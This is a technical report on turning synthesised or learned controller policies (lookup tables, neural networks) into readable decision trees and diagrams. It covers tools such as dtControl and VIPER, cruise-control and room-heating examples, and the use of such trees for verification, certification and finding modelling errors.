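# Inspectable policies for autonomous controllers: validating, certifying and patching them

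## What a policy is and what makes it inspectable

An autonomous controller is the part of a machine that repeatedly reads the machine's situation and chooses what to do next. Thermostats and car cruise control use simple ones. Engineers wrote the rules of early controllers by hand. Today a computer often produces them, either through controller synthesis, where an algorithm works out acceptable actions from a mathematical description of the system, or through reinforcement learning, where a program improves its behaviour by trial and reward. These rules tend to be hard to read, because synthesis typically gives a table with one entry for every situation and reinforcement learning typically gives a neural network. Some researchers therefore want to rewrite them in a form that people can follow, such as a small set of nested yes-or-no tests. They expect the readable version to be easier to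 check, implement, certify and repair.

### States, actions and policies

*SOS* (2019), a paper on making controllers smaller, describes the usual cruise-control set-up, in which two cars drive one behind the other and the engineer controls only the rear one. The rear car's first goal is to keep a safe distance, and its second is to stay as close to the front car as safety allows.

The state is the list of values that describe the system at one moment. Here it has three: the car's own speed, the front car's speed and the distance between them. An action is something the controller can do in a state, in this case decelerate, stay in neutral or accelerate. The policy is the rule that gives an action for every state. *dtControl* (Jackermeier, 2020), a thesis on representing controllers, uses "controller", "policy", "strategy" and "scheduler" as synonyms, as does much of the literature. In this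 report, "policy" means the rule and "controller" means the part of the machine that follows it.

A policy is a function from the set of states S to the set of actions A. Many synthesised controllers are permissive, meaning they allow several actions in some states, so the function instead maps each state to a non-empty subset of A. Permissiveness is useful in the car because several actions are often safe, and engineers can use the second goal to choose among them. They can also reduce the subsets, often to one action per state, which is called determinisation.

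A policy of this kind depends only on the present state, but an engineer who needs the controller to remember something can add it to the state as another variable.

### One policy, written twice

Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021), in *dtControl 2.0*, present a tool that turns controllers into decision trees, and they use a fragment of a cruise-control policy to explain the format. The part of the tree that matters here looks like this:

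```
own speed > 0?
 |-- yes: front car's speed > 4?
 |         |-- yes: (another branch)
 |         |-- no:  decelerate or stay in neutral
 |-- no:  (another branch)
```

Each test is a predicate, and each end point, or leaf, holds the allowed actions. Take the state in which both cars have speed 4 and the distance is 10. The car's own speed is above 0, so the reader follows "yes". The front car's speed is 4, which is not above 4, so the reader follows "no" and arrives at a leaf with two actions, decelerate and stay in neutral. The controller may not accelerate. (The commentary beside the example in the paper says that all three actions are allowed, which contradicts the leaf. Anyone who follows the two tests can catch the slip, and that is a small point in favour of the format.)

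A lookup table stores the same policy as one entry per state:

| Own speed | Front car's speed | Distance | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | decelerate, neutral |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | decelerate, neutral |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | decelerate, neutral |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | decelerate, neutral |

The first row is the state just traced, and the other three come from applying the same two tests to other states. A negative speed means the car is reversing, which the model permits. A reader can see immediately from the tree that this branch doesn't use distance, but with the table would have to guess that from the pattern in only four rows.

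The rows also form a sequence. Suppose that the front car brakes as hard as it can while the car behind stays in neutral. Ashok and colleagues give the equation of motion for their model:

new distance = distance + (front speed − own speed) × t + ½ × (front acceleration − own acceleration) × t²

Braking corresponds to an acceleration of −2 and neutral to 0. With steps of one second, the distance goes from 10 to 9, then to 6, then to 1, and in the fourth second the cars collide. The branch allowed neutral every time. The fragment is an illustration taken from a larger policy, which avoids this collision because its main tests calculate the worst-case distance before they allow the car to accelerate or stay in neutral. But the example shows why engineers analyse the closed loop, meaning the controller and the system it controls together over time. Each action changes the state, and the new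 state determines the next action, so a person can understand each decision correctly without knowing what the sequence will lead to.

### What a reader can learn from each form

A lookup table shows exactly what the controller does in a given state, but it is almost no help with general questions, such as whether the car ever accelerates when the gap is short. In practice, tables can run to hundreds of thousands of rows or more, and *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) argues that their size and lack of structure make them too hard for even domain experts to understand. Jackermeier makes a related complaint about debugging, that a verification tool may give an engineer a table that demonstrates a fault, but the engineer can hardly use it to find the cause.

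Binary decision diagrams are an older, more compact way to store the same information, as a network of yes-or-no tests with shared branches. They break each variable into bits, so a test checks one bit of the speed, for example, rather than the speed itself, and a human reader can't tell what the test means.

A neural-network policy computes its action by passing the state through layers of learned numerical weights. Anyone with a copy can enter any state, even one that nobody listed in advance, and see which action comes out. But no single place in the network holds the rule about the front car's speed. Some methods produce importance maps, which highlight the inputs that affected a decision. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, object that these maps don't show how the network used those inputs, which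 an engineer needs to know to correct a fault.

An inspectable policy is written so that a person can read which conditions lead to which action. Decision trees and short programs are the main examples, and they are closely related because nested if-else statements can express any decision tree. Engineers can build a tree from an existing table, or extract one from a neural network by training the tree to imitate it. Reading the policy shows what the controller does and which variables it ignores, but not why the threshold for the front car's speed is 4 instead of 5, whether the speed sensor is accurate, or whether the equations describe a real road.

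How much the reader gains from the tree depends a good deal on its predicates. The simplest predicates compare one variable with one number. Others compare a weighted sum of several variables with a number. This often makes the tree smaller, but Ashok and colleagues warn that weights chosen by an algorithm can make it harder to explain. They also describe a model that numbers the colours red, blue and green as 0, 1 and 2. A tree built on those numbers can test the size of a colour, which is easy to evaluate but meaningless. A long formula from physics, however, may be clear to an engineer who recognises it as a stopping distance.

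### Three properties under one word

Writers often call a policy "interpretable" or "explainable" without saying which of three properties they mean: that a person can trace a single decision from state to action, that a person can work through the whole policy and keep it in mind, or that a machine can analyse the policy efficiently.

A person can be able to trace each of a policy's decisions without being able to understand the policy as a whole. In a decision tree with several thousand nodes, anyone can trace a decision by following one path, and a machine may well be able to analyse the tree, but nobody can understand the whole tree at once. Ashok and colleagues already consider a tree of 987 nodes too large to explain. Kohler and colleagues make the same distinction under the heading "Transparency is not enough", where they complain that some earlier methods produced policies whose steps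 a person could follow but which had too many rules to interpret.

A lookup table shows that the three properties are distinct, because it has only two of them. A person can easily trace a decision by finding its row, and a computer can search the rows quickly, but the table isn't readable as a whole. The case for replacing it with a tree therefore has to rest mostly on readability and, separately, on memory.

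For machine analysis, Kohler and colleagues cite 2020 work by Barceló and others on how much computation it takes to answer questions about why a model made a decision, such as what would have had to be different for the decision to change. According to their summary, an algorithm can answer such questions in polynomial time for a decision tree, but not for a multi-layer neural network. Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This is a real advantage for trees, but it applies only to analyzing the policy on its own. A proof that the car never crashes must also cover the motion of both cars, which a simple tree does not make simpler.

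Readability as a whole is the hardest of the three to measure. Most papers on decision trees for controllers count nodes. Kohler and colleagues also use computing time as a proxy, and report that their tree programs take 79 microseconds per decision on average, against 466 for the neural networks. This proxy seems weak, because a fast program can be as hard to understand as a slow one. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the real test is how well a human understands the policy's intent, and they suggest measuring this through experiments with people.

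### Validation, verification, certification and patching

A readable policy is claimed to help with several different tasks, and an example from Weinhuber (2020), *Learning Domain-Specific Predicates in Decision Trees for Explainable Controller Representation*, helps to separate them. In it, a controller switches the heaters in ten connected rooms on and off. The specification, a precise statement of what the controlled system must or must not do, requires every room to stay between 18 and 20 degrees at all times.

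Verification means checking, by proof where possible, that the controller meets this specification. In model checking, the method Weinhuber describes, an algorithm examines the states of a mathematical model of the rooms and heaters and either confirms that the specification holds or produces a counterexample, which is a state or run in which a room leaves the permitted range. Where the state varies continuously, engineers often use reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state that the closed loop can enter from given starting states. Ordinary testing is weaker than either method because tests can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none, a point Jackermeier repeats from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra.

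Validation means checking that the controller, its model and its specification are what people need. For example, the tenants may want cooler bedrooms at night, or the model may leave out the effect of an open window. In either case, the building will be uncomfortable even if the proof is flawless. An algorithm can't do validation alone, because it requires comparing a formal description with what people want and with the world outside the model.

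Certification is an authority's decision, based on evidence, that a system may be used. The evidence can include proofs and test results, but the assessor also has to judge whether it is sufficient and relevant.

Patching begins after the system is in service. If one room overheats every afternoon, an engineer patches the controller by changing it to correct the fault. If the patch leaves a different room too cold, it has introduced a regression, a fault in behaviour that was correct before.

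### The argument for inspectable policies

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list explainability among nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory. They write that a system's owners and operators need reassurance about what the controller will do, and that when it makes an error, "being able to understand the error's origins *a posteriori* is essential". Ashok and colleagues extend the claim to engineers and authorities. They argue that only explainable controllers can be "understood, trusted and implemented by the engineers", and they connect explainability with certification and debugging. Kinská and colleagues write that engineers are reluctant to use controllers that they "cannot understand (and thus sensibly maintain and certify)", and add that explaining a controller helps to validate the model behind it.

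These passages set out motives. They explain why somebody would want a readable policy, and none of them measures whether engineers or assessors who have one do better work. To be testable, the argument needs to be broken into separate premises:

1. Engineers can put a policy that performs well enough into a form that a person can read as a whole.
2. People who read that form find mistakes in the model or the specification that they would otherwise have missed.
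3. The form makes it easier to prove that the closed loop meets its specification.
4. Engineers can put the policy on the actual machine more cheaply, and without changing what it does.
5. An authority can use the readable policy as evidence when it decides on certification.
6. When a fault appears after deployment, engineers can trace it to a part of the policy and patch that part without causing regressions.
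7. Together these gains are worth more than what the conversion costs, including when the alternative is to keep the neural network and monitor it.

Some of the premises could hold even if others fail. Premises 2 and 5 depend on the first, because an assessor who reads a few paths of an enormous tree learns little about the rest. Premise 3 needs only a policy that a machine can analyse, so a tree with several thousand nodes might support it. Premise 4 depends on size and simple structure, and it could hold even if nobody read the policy. Premise 6 is mixed, because an engineer can trace one bad decision along a single path through the tree, but editing a test near the top changes the behaviour of every branch below it.

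## Getting a policy into an inspectable form

How an engineer gets a readable policy depends on what they start with. A synthesis tool usually produces a table, which they can convert into a decision tree without changing any decisions. If they also have a probabilistic model of the system and can accept a slightly worse policy, they can often get a much smaller tree. If they have only a neural network, they have to train a tree to imitate it. If they have no policy yet, they can try to learn a tree from scratch.

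### Converting a table exactly

dtControl, the tool that Jackermeier helped to write, builds a tree from the top down:

1. If every state in the table has the same set of allowed actions, make a leaf with that set and stop.
2. Otherwise, choose a predicate and divide the table into the states where it is true and the states where it is false.
3. Do the same again with each of the two smaller tables.

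The choice of predicate in step 2 determines the size of the tree. Finding the smallest possible tree is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it for large tables. Instead, the tool greedily picks the predicate at each node that leaves the two parts as uniform as possible, and it doesn't revise earlier choices.

The usual measure of uniformity is Shannon's entropy. For a table C it is

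H(C) = −Σ p_B log₂ p_B

where the sum runs over the sets of actions B that occur in C, and p_B is the fraction of states that have the set B. The entropy is 0 when all states agree and 1 when half of them have one set and half another.

Suppose a table has eight states, of which four allow only braking and four allow braking or neutral. Its entropy is 1. One predicate separates a single state from the other seven. Another splits the table into two groups of four, each with three states of one kind and one of the other. Both rules below choose the predicate with the lower score. Ashok and colleagues weight the entropy of each part by its size, which gives 0.86 for the first predicate and 0.81 for the second, so they choose the second. The formula in Jackermeier adds the two entropies without weights, which gives 0.99 and 1.62, so it selects the first. Both rules lead to a correct tree, because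 the procedure only stops when every leaf is uniform, but the trees may differ in size.

That stopping rule is unusual. In ordinary machine learning, people keep a tree from fitting its data perfectly, because the data contain noise and the tree has to work on new cases. A synthesised table has no noise, since the synthesis algorithm has established that each row is acceptable. A single wrong leaf could cover the state in which the car crashes, so the aim is to overfit. A perfect fit also means that anything engineers have proved about the table's decisions holds for the tree's. Ashok and colleagues found that a variant of entropy designed to prevent overfitting made their trees larger, for example 89 nodes instead of 48 on a model of a network protocol.

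### Choosing one action per state

An exact tree can be far from readable, as in the ten-room heating system. In Jackermeier's version, only two of the rooms have heaters, and the synthesis tool SCOTS produced a permissive controller with 52,488 state-action pairs over 26,244 states, an average of two allowed actions per state. The exact tree for this controller has 8,648 tests.

One way to shrink it is to determinise the table first, keeping only the action with the smallest control input in each state. The resulting tree has 2,703 tests, still far too many to read. This method chooses each state's action without regard to whether the choice simplifies the tree.

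dtControl can postpone the choice instead. Its MaxFreq method counts how many states allow each action and provisionally gives every state the most common action that it allows. It then chooses a predicate, splits the table, and counts again in each part. On the heating table, this leads to a tree with 3 tests:

```
room 2 at most 20.625 degrees?
 |-- yes: room 5 at most 20.625 degrees?
 |         |-- yes: both heaters on
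 |         |-- no:  first heater on, second off
 |-- no:  room 5 at most 20.625 degrees?
           |-- yes: first heater off, second on
           |-- no:  both heaters off
```

Anyone who reads the four leaves can see that this is just two thermostats. The first heater depends only on room 2 and the second only on room 5, and the other eight temperatures play no part. (The permitted range is presumably not the 18 to 20 degrees of Weinhuber's example, since these heaters stay on above 20.)

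MaxFreq can build a larger tree than necessary because it chooses the actions at a node before it compares the predicates there. Ashok and colleagues give an example with six states in two columns of three. All the states on the left allow action a, all those on the right allow b, and the top two in each column also allow c. Since c is the most common action, MaxFreq assigns it to the top four states and then needs a second test to separate the bottom two. A single test between the columns would have been enough, with a assigned to the left and b to the right. The newer version of the tool uses a measure that accounts for actions shared between states, so it can find this split. It produced a smaller tree than MaxFreq in five of seven case studies and one of the same size in the other two.

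The table below compares the sizes of the exact and determinised trees in five of those cases. Sizes include all nodes, leaves as well as tests, so the heating tree with 3 tests has 7 nodes. The exact sizes come from Jackermeier and the determinised ones from Ashok and colleagues.

| Controller | States | Exact tree, simple predicates | Determinised tree | Determinised binary decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
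| Ten rooms | 26,244 | 17,297 | 7 | 128 |
| Helicopter | 280,539 | 6,347 | 123 | 870 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 987 | 3 | 1,448 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 338,389 | 31,499 | 18,186 |
| Traffic | 16,639,662 | 12,573 | 97 | no result in 3 hours |

Whether determinisation is harmless depends on the specification. If the specification only requires that something bad never happens, determinisation preserves the guarantee. A safe permissive controller allows an action only if the system will stay safe whichever allowed actions follow, so removing some of these actions doesn't add an unsafe one.

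If the specification says that the system must eventually reach a goal, determinisation can produce a controller that violates it. Kinská and colleagues describe a system with two states, s and t. From s, the controller can go left to the goal or right to t. From t, it can go right to the goal or left to s. Each action is acceptable on its own, because the goal remains reachable with certainty. But a determinised controller that goes right in s and left in t will move between the two states forever. The remedy is to build the permissive controller so that it allows only actions that have some chance of bringing the system closer to the goal. The system will then reach the goal whichever allowed actions the determinised controller uses.

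### Using the physics of the car

Determinisation can also preserve safety but make the controller perform badly on its other goals. For the cruise-control car, the synthesis tool Uppaal Stratego produced a 418 MB table with about 300,000 lines. Ashok and colleagues turned it into an exact tree with 987 nodes, and then into a determinised tree with 3 nodes (one test and two leaves). The smaller tree makes the car brake until it reaches its minimum speed. This prevents it from hitting the car in front but does nothing to meet the second goal, which was to stay close to that car.

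They also built an 11-node tree that keeps every action the original table allowed, using predicates derived from the equation of motion. The worst the car in front can do is brake at −2 from now on. To test an action, suppose the car behind takes it for one step and then brakes as well, until both cars have reached the model's minimum speed of −6. The action is safe if the distance between them is still above the required threshold.

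The result takes only a few lines to work out for steps of one second. Let u be a car's speed measured from the minimum, so u = speed + 6. A car that brakes at 2 needs u/2 seconds to reach the minimum, and its average u over that time is u/2, so it gains u²/4 on a car already travelling at the minimum speed. The front car therefore gains u_f²/4. The car behind, with acceleration a in the first second, gains u_o + a/2 in that second and (u_o + a)²/4 while it brakes. So

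final distance = d + u_f²/4 − u_o − a/2 − (u_o + a)²/4

When both cars are moving at speed 4 and are 20 apart, u is 10 for each. If the car behind accelerates (a = 2), the final distance is −2, so the cars crash. If it stays in neutral (a = 0), the final distance is 10, and if it brakes immediately, the final distance is 20. With a threshold of 5, for example, the controller should allow neutral and braking but not acceleration.

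The actions can also be ordered by safety, since neutral and braking are safe whenever acceleration is, except in a special case at minimum speed. The tree can therefore test first whether acceleration is safe and, if it isn't, whether neutral is. The remaining tests deal with the minimum speed and the maximum speed of 14.

The squares in the formula make the boundary between safe and unsafe states curved, which is why the other exact trees are so much larger. Predicates that compare one variable with one number can only approximate the curve by a staircase, and each step needs another test. Weighted sums of variables allow sloping cuts, but these are still flat, and the smallest such tree in Jackermeier has 747 nodes. The ten rooms have no such curve, and there weighted sums reduced the exact tree from 8,649 leaves to 67 without removing any allowed action.

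dtControl did not discover the physical predicates on its own. The user types in a template, such as d + (v_o − v_f) × c₀ > c₁, and the tool fits the unknown numbers. The user can also give each kind of predicate a priority. With a priority of ½ for weighted sums and 1 for simple tests, for example, the tool uses a weighted sum only if it is at least twice as good by the entropy measure.

This makes the 11-node tree a less general success than it looks. An engineer who can write down the stopping-distance formula has nearly designed the controller by hand. The conversion still adds a check, because the tree has to match all 300,000 rows and any mistake in the formula would show up as extra branches. It also led Ashok and colleagues to a fault in the model. But for a system whose physics nobody can write in a line or two, there may be no such template.

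### Accepting a small loss

All the trees so far follow the table in every state, or at least choose among the actions that it allows there. Many of those states hardly matter. Kinská and colleagues use this in dtControl 2+ε, which works on Markov decision processes, meaning models in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. The value V of a policy is, for example, its probability of reaching a goal from the initial state. The user specifies a permitted loss ε, and the tool looks for a small tree that satisfies

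|V(tree) − V(best policy)| ≤ ε

In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a place in need of repair without hitting obstacles. It can move in four directions, but each time there is a 10% chance that it slides south instead. The older dtControl 2.0 needs 33 nodes to represent the best policy. Some of these cover places the robot never reaches under that policy. By ignoring them and making similar reductions, the new tool reduces the tree to 21 nodes with no loss. With ε = 0.001, it reduces the tree to 5. With this tree, the robot goes up to the top edge, right to the corner, and down. This is slightly worse than the best policy, because the robot may slide into an obstacle on the way up.

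The tool first uses Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems, to calculate the best value and a policy that achieves it. Where it can, it adds other equally good actions to the policy. It then deletes states from the table where the choice of action makes little or no difference. These include states that the policy can't reach, states where every action is equally good, and states where even the worst behaviour would change the value by less than ε. It also deletes a state if the system is certain to pass through the same later state whatever the controller does.

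Next, the tool builds a tree from what is left and may stop splitting before the leaves are uniform. It also tries to prune the tree by replacing a test and its two leaves with a single leaf. Either shortcut could lose more than ε in value, so Storm calculates the resulting tree's value, and the tool undoes the shortcut if the loss is too large. This check is the main advance over a 2015 method that also ignored rarely visited states. That method used simulation to find the important states, and its trees sometimes lost more value than the user had permitted.

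Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 models and counted a tree of up to 15 nodes as small enough to explain. They obtained such a tree for 15 models with no permitted loss (ε = 0), for 28 with ε at one in a million, and for 30 with ε at one in a hundred. Part of the increase from 15 to 28 is due to numerical errors, which prevented the tool from returning any tree for some models when ε was exactly 0.

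The new tool was also compared with two recent competitors. dtPaynt, which searches possible trees for the shallowest one that is good enough, solved only 15 of the 38 models, and in 9 of those its tree was larger than the new tool's. dtNESt, which builds a tree with dtControl and then uses dtPaynt to shrink parts of it, did much better, but the new tool's trees were at most half the size of dtNESt's for 23 models and at most a tenth for 10. The comparison somewhat favours the new tool, because its result was the smallest tree from 12 configurations and it could use the permitted loss. dtNESt ran without a loss because it mostly failed with internal errors when one was allowed. The new tool's advantage is probably real, but a user who runs one configuration should expect less.

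The small trees also don't give a usable action for every state. If a tree recommends an action that isn't available in the current state, the controller picks an available one at random. For 18 of the 38 models, at ε = 0.01, the whole tree is a single leaf that names one action, so the controller takes that action whenever it is available and a random one otherwise. This may be a real finding about the model, but it is an odd policy to install in a machine. Kinská and colleagues point out that users can switch off the reductions that depend on the random fallback.

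The guarantee also covers only runs that start in the model's initial state. If somebody moves the robot to a place that the tool deleted as unreachable, the tree will still output an action, but with no guarantee that it is a good one. ε needs to be set carefully when the value is a probability of staying safe, because even a loss of 0.01 lets the tool replace a policy that never fails with one that fails in one run out of a hundred.

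### Sharing branches

Engineers can also shrink a policy without leaving any decisions out by writing repeated ones only once, as binary decision diagrams do with their shared branches. The result can be much smaller than a tree, which has to repeat a group of tests wherever it needs them. For example, a controller might read ten switches and act only if an odd number of them are on. A tree that tests one switch at a time needs 1,024 leaves, because every switch matters on every path. A diagram needs only 19 tests, because after each switch it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even.

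Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, combine this sharing with the readable tests of a tree. They take the predicates from a tree built by dtControl, put them in a fixed order, and merge identical parts. The fixed order can produce impossible paths, such as one where "x > 2" is true but "x > 0" is false, so a further step removes them. Another step merges more nodes by changing the diagram's output in states outside the original table. The result matches the table in every listed state but may differ from the tree in other states.

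These diagrams had 77% fewer tests on average than ordinary binary decision diagrams, while trees had 73% fewer. In about half of the cases, the diagram was no larger than the tree. So the gain over trees is modest on most models, though it can be very large, as with the switches. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that merging also makes a policy easier to understand, much as programmers avoid duplicating code. That seems right for somebody reading down from the first test, but it is less obvious for an engineer tracing back from a bad action, because a shared node can be reached by several paths.

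### Extracting a tree from a neural network

None of these methods works directly on a neural network, because it has no table to convert. The engineer has to collect examples of what the network does and train a tree on those.

The most obvious approach is to fit a tree to a record of the states the network visits and the actions it takes, but the tree tends to go wrong once it controls the system. A small mistake takes it to a state the network would never have entered, and the record has no example of what to do there. An earlier method called DAgger addresses this by running the imitator and recording what the original policy would have done in each state it reaches.

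VIPER, the algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, adds a way of deciding which examples matter most. It works in rounds:

1. Run the current policy several times and record the states it visits. In the first round the current policy is the network itself, and after that it is the latest tree.
2. For each of these states, record the action that the network would take, and add the pair to the examples from earlier rounds.
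3. Draw a new training set from all the examples, with the important states more likely to appear.
4. Train a new tree on that set with a standard algorithm.
5. After the last round, test all the trees and keep the best.

To measure importance, Bastani and colleagues use two quantities that reinforcement learning often provides anyway. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the controller takes action a in state s and follows the network from then on. V(s) is the total reward to expect if it follows the network from the start. The weight of a state is

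weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where the minimum is over all actions a. In words, it is what the worst possible action would cost. On an empty road, it may hardly matter whether the car accelerates now or a second later, so the weight is close to 0. Just behind a braking lorry, the wrong action can end the journey, and the weight is large. If the worst action costs 1 point in the first state and 100 in the second, VIPER draws the second a hundred times as often. The tree then spends its limited number of tests where mistakes are expensive.

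Bastani and colleagues show that counting mistakes isn't enough, using a small constructed example in which it would select the worse of two policies, "always go left" and "always go right". The first agrees with the original policy in almost every state that it visits, but its few mistakes lose it the entire reward. The second disagrees much more often and still earns nearly the maximum.

A general version of the method also has a proven bound. With high probability, one of the policies it produces falls short of the original's total reward by at most T × L plus a term that barely grows, where T is the number of steps in a run and L is the weighted training error. The corresponding bound for DAgger has an extra factor for the most reward that one wrong action can lose, and this factor can itself grow with T. But the proof relies on a kind of smoothness that decision trees lack, so it doesn't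 cover VIPER, where the weighting is a well-motivated heuristic.

In Bastani and colleagues' experiments, the trees earned a perfect score in a version of the video game Pong, in a simpler game based on it, and in cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. They were about a tenth of the size of DAgger's trees. However, "relatively small" in this paper means fewer than 1,000 nodes. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could prove things about, and they succeeded. An engineer who wants to read the policy may need a much smaller tree, which could perform worse.

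For Pong, the tree also received the positions of the ball and paddles as numbers instead of the screen image. Someone has to supply such variables before the tree's branching conditions can be readable. Extraction also doesn't guarantee that the tree and the network agree outside the sampled states, so testing the network gives only weak evidence about the tree.

### Learning a tree directly

Training a network only to replace it with a tree may seem roundabout. If an engineer learned a tree from the start, they could fix its size in advance, and training would improve the reward rather than the tree's resemblance to a network.

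Trees are hard to improve in small steps. Training a neural network involves adjusting each weight slightly and measuring whether the result gets better. Moving a threshold in a tree slightly usually changes nothing, until the threshold passes a state that matters and the decision there changes completely. Bastani and colleagues reported that an earlier method for learning trees by reinforcement learning failed even on cart-pole. They also noted that policies written as short programs, which other researchers had produced by combining program search and imitation, did worse than neural networks on the same task. Drawing on earlier research, they suggest that networks do better because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. If that is correct, a good tree may well exist even where direct learning fails to find it, which is why it makes sense to train the network first.

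Those results are from 2018, and search methods have since improved but are still limited to small problems. One method that Kinská and colleagues describe, OMDT, finds the best possible tree of a given size but doesn't scale beyond a depth of 3, or at most seven tests. dtPaynt, the tool that solved 15 of their 38 models, outperforms it. Kinská and colleagues leave several newer ways to learn trees by reinforcement learning out of the comparison because none lets the user control how much performance is lost. For now, direct search seems most useful when the engineer expects a very small tree to be enough, or for shrinking part of a larger tree, as dtNESt does.

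### Policies that stay large

Sometimes none of these methods produces a readable policy. The tree for the truck with a trailer still has 31,499 nodes after determinisation with the newer method. A run with weighted sums in Jackermeier reached 25,221 nodes, which is hardly easier to read. The aircraft controller in the same paper has only one action for each of its 2,135,056 states, so there is nothing to determinise, and its exact tree has 913,857 nodes.

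Most policies have no short description, as a counting argument shows. With 1,000 states and two actions, there are 2^1000 different policies. Whatever language is used, there are fewer than 2^900 descriptions shorter than 900 bits, and each describes only one policy. So fewer than one policy in 2^100 can have such a description. The rest need at least 900 bits, which is little better than the 1,000 bits needed to list the action for each state. Ashok and colleagues describe the extreme case for decision trees, where every state has a different action. The tree then needs a leaf for every state and almost as many tests, so it is about twice the size of the table. One of their models came close to this, with a table of 241 states becoming a tree of 373 nodes.

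In real machines, similar states usually call for similar actions, and the physics or rules of the system determine the boundaries where the action changes. This regularity is why the methods work as often as they do. It also means a huge tree doesn't prove that the policy is complicated. The car's tree had 987 nodes because it used straight cuts on a curved boundary.

A tree can also be huge because the table it represents contains arbitrary choices. In a model called pnueli-zuck.5, five processes compete for a shared resource, and the policy's table has 303,427 states. dtControl 2.0 needed 150,341 nodes to represent it, three times as many as the 50,128 in a binary decision diagram. Storm had exported one action for each state even where many were equally good, and dtControl reproduced all those choices. The specification only requires one of the processes to reach a certain point eventually.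 Kinská and colleagues found that a tree with one node achieves this with probability 1 by always choosing the same action, or a random one where that action isn't available. Ashok and colleagues had already suspected in 2021 that a permissive table from Storm would give smaller trees.

So an engineer with an enormous tree should first check whether the table contains choices that don't matter, and then whether better predicates exist. The truck's table was permissive, and the tool had already used that freedom. That leaves the search for better predicates. Ashok and colleagues worked out the physics for the car but give no such tree for the truck, so we don't yet know whether the truck's policy is complicated or only looks complicated when expressed in simple tests. Until someone finds better predicates, the policy can't be read as a whole.

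## Validating a controller by reading its policy

A tree small enough to read lets engineers look for mistakes that no proof can find. A proof checks the controller against a model and a specification, and assumes both are correct. If the model's brakes are twice as strong as the real ones, the controller can pass and the car can still crash. Synthesis has the same weakness because it works from the same model and specification, and a tree that copies every decision in the table also copies the effects of any mistake in the model. Nancy Leveson, a software-safety researcher cited in *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), argues that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than from errors in implementing them.

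A reader can catch some of these mistakes because they know things that nobody wrote into the model, such as how a sensible driver behaves on an empty road.

### How to read a tree

An engineer can work through a tree in four steps:

1. For each action, list the conditions under which the controller allows it. To do this, find every leaf that contains the action, join the tests on the path to that leaf with "and", and join the paths with "or".
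2. Mark every action that would make no sense to somebody who knows the machine.
3. Note which variables no test uses, and ask whether the controller can really ignore them.
4. Look for states that have no row in the original table, including impossible sensor readings, and see which action the tree gives there.

The heating tree from the last section shows why the list in step 1 is useful. Two of its leaves switch the first heater on. Joining them cancels their opposite tests on room 5, so only the test on room 2 remains. This is easy to see in a tree with four leaves, but in a tree with forty, the same rule may be scattered over a dozen branches, and the list gathers it in one place.

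Step 4 requires the table as well as the tree, because a tree gives an action for any input. If the sensor in room 2 breaks and reports 0 degrees, the tree keeps the first heater on for as long as the fault lasts. The table presumably has no row for 0 degrees, so neither the synthesis algorithm nor an engineer chose this action.

The engineer then has to trace each oddity to its source. Suppose a cruise-control tree allows only braking when the car in front is 200 metres away. If the original permissive table also allows neutral or acceleration in that state, determinisation removed them, and the policy is at fault. If the table allows only braking, the synthesis algorithm must have found that any other action could lead to a violation, and a model checker can produce a run that demonstrates it. If that run could never happen on a road, for example because the front car stops dead from full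 speed, the model is wrong. If the run could happen but nobody would object to it, the specification is wrong, perhaps because somebody typed a minimum distance of 190 metres instead of 19. If the run is both realistic and dangerous, the engineer's intuition was mistaken.

### What readers have found

The real cruise-control case began with the same symptom. In *dtControl: Decision Tree Learning Algorithms for Controller Representation* (2020), the first paper on the tool, Ashok, Jackermeier, Jagtap and colleagues report that a tree with very few nodes made it obvious that the car slows down when the car in front is far away. This led to the discovery of a bug in the model, which did not describe the behaviour the engineers had intended. The synthesis tool that produced the table guarantees safety, and its guarantee was sound but applied to the wrong system.

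It's less clear how the engineers got from the symptom to the bug. In the later paper on dtControl 2.0, Ashok and colleagues credit the discovery to their 11-node tree, which keeps every allowed action. But the tree in the 2020 paper was probably determinised, since the exact trees from that version of the tool had hundreds of nodes. In a determinised tree, braking at long range is weak evidence of a bug, because the 3-node tree from the last section would brake at every distance even if the model were perfect. Someone must therefore have also checked something else, presumably the full table or the model itself, but Ashok and colleagues describe the discovery in one sentence, which leaves out this step.

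The tree for the ten-room building uses only the temperatures of rooms 2 and 5, so, as Ashok, Jackermeier, Jagtap and colleagues point out, the building needs sensors in two rooms instead of ten. The table would have hidden this. But the finding shows only that, in the model, one acceptable policy can do without the other eight temperatures. If the model leaves out open windows and a tenant in room 8 opens one, a building with two sensors can't detect that room 8 is getting cold. A cautious engineer would keep all ten sensors for a trial period and remove eight once the measurements had matched the model.

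In the dtControl 2.0 paper, Ashok and colleagues also mention a manufacturing case in which an expert used dtControl to gain insight into a controller and validate it. Their source is a 2020 private communication from Jonis Kiesbye, so other researchers can't check what the expert found. Live Lab's web page at Masaryk University, *Explaining Controllers via Decision Trees*, lists a 2022 conference paper that Kiesbye wrote with two of the tool's authors. Its title mentions planning with decision-tree controllers but not manufacturing, so it's unclear whether the paper concerns the same case.

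These reports come from the people who built the tool, and they have no comparison group. Nobody gave the same faulty model to a second team with a simulator and no tree, so we can't tell whether the tree was necessary. A simulated drive on an empty road might have shown the unwanted braking within a minute. We also don't know how many faults the readers missed, or how many trees they read without finding anything. There seem to be few other cases. Kinská and colleagues list bug detection among the uses of decision trees, but they cite only two works for it, and one is the dtControl 2.0 paper. So a reader can find a modelling error this way, but we don't know how often that happens.

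### Experiments on reading specifications

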